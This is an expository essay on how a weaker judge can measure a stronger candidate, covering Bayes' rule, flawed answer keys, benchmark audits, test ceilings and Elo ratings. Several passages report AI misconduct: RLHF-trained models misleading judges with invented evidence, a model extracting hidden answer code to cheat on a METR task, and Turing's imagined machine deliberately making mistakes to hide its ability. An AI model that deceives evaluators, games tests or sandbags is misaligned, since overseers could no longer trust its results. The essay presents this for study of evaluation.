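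Hardy described his reaction in a lecture that he published in 1937. He recognised some of the formulas as known theorems. Others were integrals, a subject in which he was an expert, and he managed to prove some of those with more trouble than he had expected. A few formulas defeated him completely. One of them was

1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) × e^(2π/5).

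The left side is a continued fraction, which repeats the same pattern for ever. Hardy had never seen anything like it. He concluded that it must be true because, if it were false, "no one would have had the imagination to invent" it. He also rejected fraud as an explanation, because great mathematicians are more common than frauds with that much skill.

G. N. Watson and others later proved the formulas that Hardy could not prove, and Bruce Berndt and his colleagues spent decades going through Ramanujan's notebooks and found few serious mistakes. But Ramanujan's letter to Hardy contained errors, including false claims about prime numbers. Hardy had recognised a great mathematician even though he could not confirm every result.

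Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played IBM's computer Deep Blue in New York in May 1997. Near the end of the first game, which Deep Blue was losing, it moved a rook to a square where the rook seemed to do nothing. Kasparov won but wanted to understand the move. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), he and his team analysed the position that night and found that the natural alternative would also have lost, though only after a long series of moves. They concluded that Deep Blue had foreseen that loss and rejected the alternative. If so, it was calculating much further ahead than Kasparov had thought possible.

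Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that the move came from a bug: the program had failed to choose a move and had fallen back on one picked at random. Kasparov resigned the next game in a position that analysts later found he could probably have drawn, and he lost the match 3½ to 2½. Silver suspects that the rook move had shaken his confidence, but nobody can test this. Deep Blue may well have been the stronger player that week, but the rook move was no evidence for Kasparov's conclusion about its strength.

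In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, played a match against AlphaGo. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play at that stage. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had already beaten, found it strange at first but soon called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and then the match by four games to one.

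DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, reported that the program had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand. People often quote this figure as a measure of brilliance, but a terrible move could be just as unusual. AlphaGo's win is better evidence that the move was good, though a player can win a long game despite one bad move. According to Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, fighting elsewhere on the board later spread to that stone, which turned out to be in just the right place. Yet in the fourth game, after a surprising move by Lee, AlphaGo played several odd moves that were bad, and it lost.

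### When a baffling answer is evidence

Bayes' rule, which Goldman used to weigh agreement between experts, also explains why these cases came out differently. Let S mean that the candidate is superior to the judge, and B that the candidate gives a baffling answer. Then

P(S given B) / P(not S given B) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(B given S) / P(B given not S)].

How strongly bafflement suggests superior ability depends on how much more often superior candidates baffle the judge than other candidates do. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is superior, and that superior candidates and the others both baffle the judge 30 per cent of the time. Among 10,000 candidates, 30 of the 100 superior ones baffle the judge, and so do 2,970 of the other 9,900. So 30 of the 3,000 baffling candidates are superior, which is 1 per cent, the same share as among all candidates.

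If superior candidates baffled the judge 60 per cent of the time and weak ones only 5 per cent, a baffling answer would raise the probability that a candidate was superior from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. If weak candidates baffled the judge 60 per cent of the time and superior ones only 30 per cent, the same answer would lower that probability from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. A mathematician who opens letters from strangers may well usually be in the second situation, since there are many ways to write nonsense. Baker and Hobson may therefore have been reasonable to expect little from such a letter, even if they were wrong about Ramanujan's.

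Kasparov's team looked for a reason why a very strong program might play the rook move, and they found one. But they hadn't asked how likely a faulty program was to play it. Clever analysts can find a reason for many moves, including random ones, so finding one after the fact did little to show whether the move came from superior ability or a fault. The team also had only one move to go on, and no way to see how the program had chosen it.

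Hardy could check other results from the same person. Some were near the limit of his own ability, and he could see that they were right and hard to find. Suppose a superior candidate gets each of three such results right nine times in ten, and a weak candidate once in ten. Each correct result then multiplies the odds that the candidate is superior by nine. If the results are independent, three correct results multiply the odds by 729, which raises a prior probability of 1 per cent to about 88 per cent. They would not be independent if the writer had copied all three from the same book, so it mattered that Hardy considered fraud.

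The baffling formulas were also less opaque than the rook move, since Kasparov didn't know whether the move was good at all. Hardy could not prove the continued fraction, but anyone with a table of exponentials can work out both sides, and both come to 0.998136. This agreement would be a remarkable coincidence if the formula were false, though it is not a proof. Hardy was baffled by how anyone could have found the formula, and a judge can be baffled in this way and still have good reason to believe that the answer is right.

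The people who watched move 37 were somewhere in between. They could not check the move when AlphaGo played it, but they knew that the program had beaten Lee the day before and Fan Hui five games to nil some months earlier. They therefore started with a prior much higher than 1 per cent and had good reason to wait before calling the move a mistake. Past results also let people predict that a stronger player will win without predicting the moves.

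### Convincing answers that are wrong

Many answers come with a fluent explanation, and the judge feels that they make sense. A judge who cannot check an answer may rely on this feeling, but wrong answers can produce it too.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed how training can make wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. The models had seven billion parameters, which was small even at the time. They answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and wrote short programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right, and ten minutes for each program.

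Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. In one version of the question task, people accepted 41 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 65 per cent after it. For programs, the figure rose from 30 to 48 per cent. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the human judges wrote for them. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's and still made more mistakes, so they had not become careless.

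The training made the judges' approval weaker evidence that an answer was correct. By Bayes' rule, even if the judges had approved every correct answer to those questions, their approval could have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by at most 1/0.41, or about 2.4, before the training and 1/0.65, or about 1.5, afterwards. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead of what looked right to hurried judges, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

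More recent systems can out-persuade human specialists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 written conversations. In one of them, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human debater or an AI system, and rated it again. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the issues and had each been paid for about eight hours of research. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

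The advantage seems to have come mainly from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The listeners were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up correlated at only 0.05 with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

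When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a judge often has to decide before the effect would fade. The experiment also differed from a test of ability, because the listeners were discussing policy with strangers and had not been asked to grade answers. Limiting the length of a candidate's answers might make the candidate less persuasive, but the experiment does not show that this would help people spot its errors. Structured debate, in which a second system attacks the first one's claims, is meant to give judges more help.

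In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people without a time limit had worked out the answers to the reading questions and written the full set of tests for the programs, so a judge with more time could have used the same methods to catch the errors. But a judge might still be fooled after years of study if the answers were beyond any human's understanding.

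## Marking a pupil with an answer key worse than the pupil

Most teachers mark with an answer key, the list of answers that a test counts as correct. A key may contain errors, so it can differ from the ground truth, the answers that are in fact correct. A pupil who knows more than the teacher who wrote the key will lose some marks for right answers.

### How the better pupil gets the lower mark

Suppose a teacher sets 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer key is right on 80 of them. Two pupils both get those 80 right, and pupil A gets 5 more right while pupil B gets 15 more. The teacher doesn't know which of the key's answers are wrong.

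A gets 80 marks on the questions where the key is right. On the other 20, A answers 5 correctly and gets no marks for them. A gets the remaining 15 wrong, but each question has only two possible answers, so A's wrong answers match the key and earn 15 marks. A's total is 95. B gets the same 80 marks, plus 5 for the mistakes B shares with the key, which makes 85. A perfect pupil would get 80. The marks rank these three pupils in reverse order of ability, and a pupil who knew exactly what the teacher knows would come top with 100.

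Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove the general case as Proposition 1 of *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. The proposition assumes that each question has only two possible answers and that every pupil is right wherever the key is right. A pupil's mark is then the key's accuracy plus the pupil's own error rate. In the example, that is 80 + (100 − true score), so each extra right answer lowers the mark by one.

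### When the conditions fail

With more than two possible answers, the pupil and the key can give different wrong answers. Suppose each question has four options, and a pupil who is wrong where the key is wrong picks the key's answer one time in three. On average, A gets 85, B about 82 and the perfect pupil still 80. The ranking is still backwards, but the gaps are smaller. If A and B never made the same mistake as the key, all three pupils would get 80.

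The second condition matters more. A pupil who misses a question that the key has right rightly loses a mark. If pupils differ mainly on such questions, marking with the key can put them in the right order. With yes-or-no questions again, if A is right 85 per cent of the time whether or not the key is right, A gets 68 marks where the key is right and 3 where it is wrong, for a total of 71. On the same assumption, B gets 77.

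| Pupil | True score | Mark if the pupil is right wherever the key is right | Mark if the key's errors are unrelated to the pupil's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 | 71 |
| B | 95 | 85 | 77 |
| Perfect pupil | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The key is 80 per cent accurate in both columns of marks. In the last one the order is right, and the teacher can even recover the true scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for human markers who make errors. If they accept a share *s* of the right answers and a share *α* of the wrong ones, and the candidate's mark is *r*, then

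true accuracy = (*r* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*).

Here *s* is 0.8 and *α* is 0.2, so B's mark of 0.77 becomes 0.95. But the teacher has to know both shares, and they may differ from pupil to pupil. In the first example, the teacher accepts 94 per cent of A's right answers but only 84 per cent of B's, so a correction worked out for A would be wrong for B.

Real candidates fall somewhere between the two columns. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using language models that are now old. They first used GPT-4's answers, 84 per cent of which were right, as the key to mark Claude Sonnet and several invented models, which they made by changing some of Claude's wrong answers to right ones. They present the result as an illustration of the reversal, even though each question had four options. In a more realistic test, they marked the ten best models on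 a public leaderboard of July 2024 with the answers of Llama-3 70B, which was 79 per cent accurate. The order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

They also made an artificial key that was right only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gave a random wrong answer. Marking with that key ranked the models in almost exactly the right order. It did better than the more accurate keys because its errors were unrelated to the models' errors. Earlier research on image classifiers and similar systems had found that the better of two systems tends to be right on nearly every item the weaker one gets right, so the teacher's unlucky case may be fairly common among machines.

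A judge's overall rate of agreement with the truth is a poor guide to whether its rankings are right. If a judge marks a share *g* of answers correctly, its average mark for a candidate can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − *g*. Two candidates are certain to come out in the right order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *g*). For a judge that agrees with experts 85 per cent of the time, the gap must exceed 30 percentage points, but leading models often differ by only two or three.

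### Correcting cheap marks with a few true ones

An examiner who can find the true answers to some of the questions can correct for errors in the key. Suppose there are 10,000 questions like the teacher's, and a panel of experts can settle any of them, but slowly and at great expense. The examiner picks 100 at random for the panel to settle. On those 100, B gets 85 by the key and 95 by the panel, so B's mark by the key is 10 percentage points too low. The examiner adds 10 percentage points to B's mark on all 10,000.

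Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

(average cheap mark on the large set) + (average of true mark minus cheap mark on the small set).

The estimate is right on average however bad the key is, because the second term measures the key's bias for this candidate. But 100 questions are a small sample, and an unlucky one would give the wrong correction. An examiner could also ignore the key and use the panel's 100 marks alone, which are right on average too, so the key's marks are worth having only if they make the estimate more precise.

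Dorner and colleagues measure their worth in true labels, meaning marks from a reliable source such as the panel. They prove that unlimited cheap marks can stretch a supply of true labels by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the cheap mark and the true mark across the candidate's answers. No method that is right on average can beat this limit if it draws its questions at random and treats the judge as a black box. Their main theorem adds that *ρ*² is at most one half when the judge marks at least half the answers correctly but no more of them than the candidate gets right. The factor is then at most two, so 500 true labels with any number of cheap marks are worth at most 1,000 true labels without them.

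This is because a strong candidate makes few mistakes, and a weaker judge makes at least as many. Suppose the candidate gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and the judge mismarks 10. The judge is most useful if it catches all 10 mistakes and marks 10 right answers as wrong. Even then, half of the answers it marks as wrong are right, *ρ*² is 4/9, and the factor is 1.8. The factor rises towards two as both the candidate and the judge approach perfection. In the worst case, the judge approves everything. It still agrees with the truth 90 per cent of the time, but its marks contain no information about which answers are wrong.

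The teacher's key is nearly as useless. For both A and B, its marks have a slightly negative correlation with the truth, with *ρ*² of about 0.009, so 100 true labels plus unlimited marks from the key are only as useful as about 101 true labels alone. Dorner and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the pupil is right wherever the teacher is, the key can never make a set of true labels as useful as one more than 1.125 times its size.

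The savings they measured were also modest. On MMLU, the factor was below two, often well below, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. It also stayed below two on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared pairs of chatbot replies in place of experts. Letting the judge give a probability instead of marking an answer right or wrong helped, but the factor still did not exceed two when the candidate was stronger than the judge. The researchers also tested the 57 subjects of MMLU separately, in case a judge that was weaker overall was stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 judged two better models, the factor was below two in every subject.

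Other methods can get around the theorem by relaxing its conditions. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a small bias in return for a steadier estimate. They use the labelled sample to work out a plausible range for the judge's error rates, then rule out any estimate that would require error rates outside that range. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, or about 30 per cent when they also grouped the answers by how confident the judge was. The gains were largest when true labels were scarce.

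A more effective way around the limit is to choose tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. The judge may then make far fewer errors than the candidate, even on tasks the judge could never have done. If the judge makes a tenth as many, the limit on the factor rises from two to twenty. The theorem assumes that judging and doing are about equally hard, so it doesn't support the only-an-equal argument.

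An examiner can still measure a superior candidate using the panel's 100 labels alone. The theorem limits how much of the panel's work a weaker judge can take over. This limit is a practical nuisance while experts can still settle the questions, but if a candidate surpasses every expert, the examiner may have no panel to ask.

### Published keys with errors

Well-known tests of AI systems have had answer keys about as bad as the teacher's. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported in June that, after human checks, a new version dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch corrected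 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. If all those errors had been wrong answers in the key, a perfect candidate would have scored only 58 per cent on the old version.

Epoch reported that scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, in posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This fits the arithmetic above. The errors lowered every model's score without rewarding the weaker ones, because FrontierMath answers are often whole numbers or formulas, and a model that gets a problem wrong will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key.

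Tests that aim to be hard are especially prone to wrong answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written by specialists and intended to be too hard for the best AI systems. Suppose writers propose 1,000 questions for such a test, and the key is wrong for 50 of them. If AI systems can answer 80 per cent of the 950 sound questions, only the other 190 are hard enough to keep. A system that correctly answers a question with a wrong key appears to fail it, so perhaps 45 of those 50 are kept too. The final test would have 235 questions, and 19 per cent of them would have wrong keys, up from 5 per cent before the selection.

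FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using its own software and independent specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30 per cent of the official answers and supported about half. Whether the other 20 per cent were correct depended on how one read the question. Ríos links the errors to the way the makers selected questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The exam's makers later did their own checks and found an error rate of 18 per cent.

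For programming tasks, the answer key is usually a set of automatic tests that a candidate's code has to pass. SWE-bench Verified has 500 such tasks, taken from real repairs to public software. OpenAI had three experts review each task when it created the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these 138. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

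That comes to 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the full set. If nobody could pass them fairly, a flawless programmer would have scored about 84 per cent. The best published score was 80.9 per cent, so there was little room for honest improvement. But models could also raise their scores by using memorised information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on memorised release notes for the software, which mentioned a detail that the tests required. A model that repeatedly matches an unreasonable answer key has probably seen the answers.

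OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI investigators working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

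Even with a correct key, the marker has to recognise when an answer means the same as the one in the key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) gave five models 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Two AI judges then compared the models' answers with the key: Omni-Judge, which came with the original problems, and the more capable GPT-5 mini. Replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. The judges disagreed most on the hardest problems.

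Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 cases where the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. In 14 of them, the problem or the answer key was at fault. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4 per cent of the rest, mostly because it marked equal expressions as different. A judge can therefore be too weak to mark a test well before the test becomes too easy to separate strong candidates.

### Rechecking the disputed answers

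A teacher who suspects the key is wrong can improve it with more time, better-informed colleagues and suitable tools. One of the 14 faulty items asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed four pairs, none containing a number larger than 3. GPT-5 gave a general equation with more solutions, including 9 and 2. This pair works because 9 × 2 − 1 is 17, 9² + 2² is 85, and 85 is 5 × 17. A teacher who could not have solved the problem can check this arithmetic and see that the key was incomplete. GPT-5 mini marked GPT-5's answer wrong because it had been instructed to trust the key, while the weaker Omni-Judge ignored the key and accepted the answer.

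Candidates can also help correct answer keys. Epoch used AI to find suspect problems before people reviewed them, and OpenAI says that more capable models have made such faults easier to find. Nobody has to trust the AI's judgement, because a person can check each possible error it identifies without having to solve hundreds of problems.

Checking every answer takes a lot of work, so a teacher will be tempted to recheck only those where the pupil and the key disagree. Suppose the panel of experts does this for pupil B. It rechecks 15 answers and finds B right on all of them, so B's mark rises from 85 to 100. That is above B's true score of 95, because the panel never looked at the 5 questions on which B and the key made the same mistake. The same method also gives 100 to A, whose true score is 85, and to the perfect pupil, so it replaces the backwards ranking with a three-way tie.

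Rechecking of this kind can only raise a mark, because every disputed answer has already been marked wrong. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was similarly one-sided. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the audit could find tests that rejected correct code but was unlikely to find many that accepted incorrect code. The audit of SWE-bench Pro also looked for lax tests, and the human reviewers named these as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks.

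It is better to use several pupils' disputes to correct one shared key. If the panel corrects the key wherever B disagrees with it and then marks everyone again, A gets 90, assuming B knows everything A knows. A and B are now in the right order, but B gets 100 and the perfect pupil only 95, because the key still has 5 errors that B shares. The teacher can find these if another pupil disputes those answers, or by rechecking a random sample of the undisputed ones. B agreed with the original key on 85 answers, including these 5, so a sample of 20 would miss all 5 about one time in four.

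The disputes are still useful if the teacher counts how many each pupil wins and loses against the key. On every undisputed question, B and the key are either both right or both wrong, so their scores can differ only because of the disputes. B wins 15 and loses none, so B's true score is 15 above the key's. A wins 5 and loses none, so A's is 5 above. The teacher now knows that both pupils are better than the key and that B is better than A, without knowing anyone's true score.

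Correcting an answer key requires someone who can settle disputes about the answers, and sometimes nobody can. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a review of *Humanity's Last Exam* in which reviewers labelled each problem, answer and explanation as valid, invalid or uncertain. Among the questions that had already raised doubts, only about half the answers were fully valid. Many of the others were wrong or hard to verify, and the reviewers labelled a good number uncertain.

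## Scales made for humans and what they read above the human range

Correcting a test's answer key makes the marks fairer, but it doesn't make the test harder. If two pupils both score 50 out of 50, the teacher can't tell from the marks that one may have only just managed it while the other could have done it years ago. Such a test has a ceiling, a level above which it no longer separates better candidates from worse ones.

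### Why a perfect score sets no upper limit

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simple model of tests, which shows how a test tells a judge less and less as candidates improve. It puts each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.

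The teacher has to work backwards, from the answers to the ability. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. For *n* equally hard questions, it is roughly

1 / √(*n* × P × (1 − P)).

With 50 questions, the formula gives these values:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of getting each question right | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | almost nil |
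| 2 | 88% | 0.44 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.06 | 40% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.85 | 88% |

The estimate is most precise for a candidate who gets about half the questions right, because each answer could easily have gone the other way. Candidates 6 and 8 units above the questions will both get nearly all of them right, so the answers hardly help the teacher tell them apart.

In this model, the best estimate of how far a candidate's ability is above the difficulty of the questions is the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. On a 50-question test, going from 25 right answers to 26 raises the estimate by 0.08 units, while going from 48 to 49 raises it by 0.71. At 50 there are no wrong answers to divide by, and the estimate is infinite. A perfect score therefore sets no upper limit on ability, but it does set a lower one, since a candidate less than 2.8 units above the questions would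 achieve it less than one time in twenty.

Small accidents also matter more near the ceiling. If a brilliant pupil copies down one answer wrongly, their estimated ability drops from unlimited to 3.9 units, the same as that of a much weaker pupil who couldn't answer one question.

If the teacher replaces all 50 questions with ones that are 6 units harder, the standard error for the strongest candidate in the table falls back to 0.28. But the teacher has to find out how hard the new questions are, usually by seeing which people can answer them. If everybody fails a question, the results put no upper limit on its difficulty, for the same reason that a perfect score puts none on a candidate's ability.

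### Too few people to norm a test on

IQ tests have too few people to compare against at the top of the scale. An IQ score is a person's rank in the population, converted to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Psychologists norm a test, or find out what rank each mark corresponds to, by giving it to a sample that represents the population.

On this scale, about one person in 740 scores above 145, and about one in 32,000 above 160. A norming sample of 2,200 people, which is large for such a test, should contain three people above 145 and probably nobody above 160. About one person in a billion would score above 190, and the expected number of living people who would score above roughly 195 is less than one.

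Some authors have still written tests for this range. Ronald Hoeflin's Mega Test, which the magazine *Omni* printed in 1985, had 48 very hard questions and no time limit. Hoeflin had no representative sample with enough high scorers, so he compared readers' results with the scores they reported from other tests. The readers had chosen to take part. The other tests also had ceilings, so Mega Test scores far above them were extrapolations.

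An IQ of 250 corresponds to a rank of about one in 10²³ people, far more than have ever lived. A machine given that score might be extremely able, but the number would come from extending a bell curve beyond the range of the human scores it was based on.

### Benchmarks that systems have outgrown

AI systems have reached the ceilings of very hard tests within months. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set of 43 problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

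If the 43 problems were equally hard, the ability estimate for a system that missed only one would have a standard error of about 1 unit, compared with 0.3 for a system that solved half of them. A better successor could improve on Astra's score by only one problem. Mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so a system could get a perfect score by knowing only what its examiners collectively knew.

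METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that looks harder to exhaust. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a system by its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. Skilled people first do the tasks against the clock. METR then fits a curve to the system's successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, so it can be written as

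P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* × (log *h* − log *t*))),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to Rasch's formula, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. It doesn't mean that the system itself works for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

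Longer tasks always exist, but somebody has to build them and pay experts to do them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. In the enlarged set, only 5 of 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could estimate the horizon only as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, so the uncertainty about this one system covered almost eleven months of progress. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

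The choice of tasks had already affected the estimates. When METR (2026) moved to the enlarged task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although none of these models had changed. In June, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) had caught the model extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. A very able candidate may find ways round a test its designers never considered, and may then get a high score through skill at breaking tests.

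METR published an update in November with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is within the interval METR had given for Mythos Preview, so these two readings alone don't establish that Astra's horizon is longer.

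Even with a perfect set of long tasks, the horizon could show only that a machine does very long pieces of human work. Some person finished every task whose length METR measured, so a system could complete them all and still be no better than a patient expert. A task that no human could ever complete has no human completion time, so it cannot be placed on the scale.

A new test can have the opposite problem, because a score of zero sets no lower limit on ability. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a set of long professional tasks on which the best system scored only 12 per cent, which leaves plenty of room to measure stronger systems. But Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that every system scored zero in law. The overall ranking also depended on which fields were counted. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12 per cent and GPT-6 Astra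 came third with 9.6, but Astra moved into first place when three fields in which safety filters had interfered were excluded.

### The Turing test

In the test Alan Turing described in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the judge cannot tell, so the test has a ceiling that harder questions could not raise.

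To pass as human in Turing's imitation game, a machine that is much better than a person has to hide its ability. In Turing's example, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds the answer comes back as 105,621, which is wrong by 100. He suggested that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because speed and accuracy would give it away. If it could also prove a theorem that no mathematician had managed to prove, it would have to withhold the proof.

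A machine scores above 50 per cent in a Turing test when judges pick it as the human more often than they pick the actual person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person. It was more convincing than the people it played against, but not necessarily cleverer, since a shy or distracted person can easily seem less human than a good actor.

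Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the Turing test as a test of outward familiarity in speech. An intelligence is outwardly familiar to the extent that it acts as people do. Passing may require considerable ability, so the test can set a minimum for the ability of a system that passes. But a superintelligence and a gifted mimic could both pass, and a superintelligence that made no effort to seem human would fail.

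### Opponents instead of questions

Chess ratings have no top mark, because a player's result depends on opponents who can improve too. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system that chess federations use. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

with a win worth 1, a draw worth ½ and a loss worth 0. This is Rasch's formula again, with an opponent in place of a question and a different unit. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After a game, the player's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* is a fixed number such as 10.

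The judge of a chess game needs to know only the rules, and can recognise checkmate without being able to find the winning moves. The hard part is finding an opponent good enough to reveal the candidate's ability.

Suppose a champion rated 2,800 plays 1,000 games against a beginner rated 1,300. Leaving draws aside, the champion would lose about one game in 5,600, so the most likely result is 1,000 wins, which sets no upper limit on the champion's rating. Now suppose nine other players are rated between them at intervals of 150 points, and each pair of neighbours plays 100 games, so the champion and the beginner never meet. The total is still 1,000 games, but the stronger player in each pair wins only about 70 per cent of the time. Adding the ten estimated gaps gives the full 1,500 points, with a standard error of about 120.

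The strongest chess programs are rated well above 3,500 on computer rating lists, while no human has reached 2,900. Programs get these ratings from long chains of games against other programs, which establish only the rating differences between programs. Putting humans on the same scale requires enough games between people and programs of similar strength, and the result may still depend on how fast the games were.

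A game can measure skill only up to perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can play perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. Chess is far more complicated, but it also has a best possible line of play. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a player who draws 98 per cent of games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest has an expected score of 0.49. Under Elo's formula, that player is rated only 7 points lower. Two players could therefore have very close chess ratings because both play almost perfectly, even if they differ greatly in other kinds of thinking.

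Counting actions is another way to leave room above the human level. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players must work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. A judge can count these actions without being able to play as well. This scale also has a limit, because no player can use fewer actions than a puzzle's shortest solution.

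Astra's scores on the same test also depended on the software around it, known as a harness. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness built by OpenAI that managed what the model kept in view, and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness. The test therefore measured the combination of model and harness.

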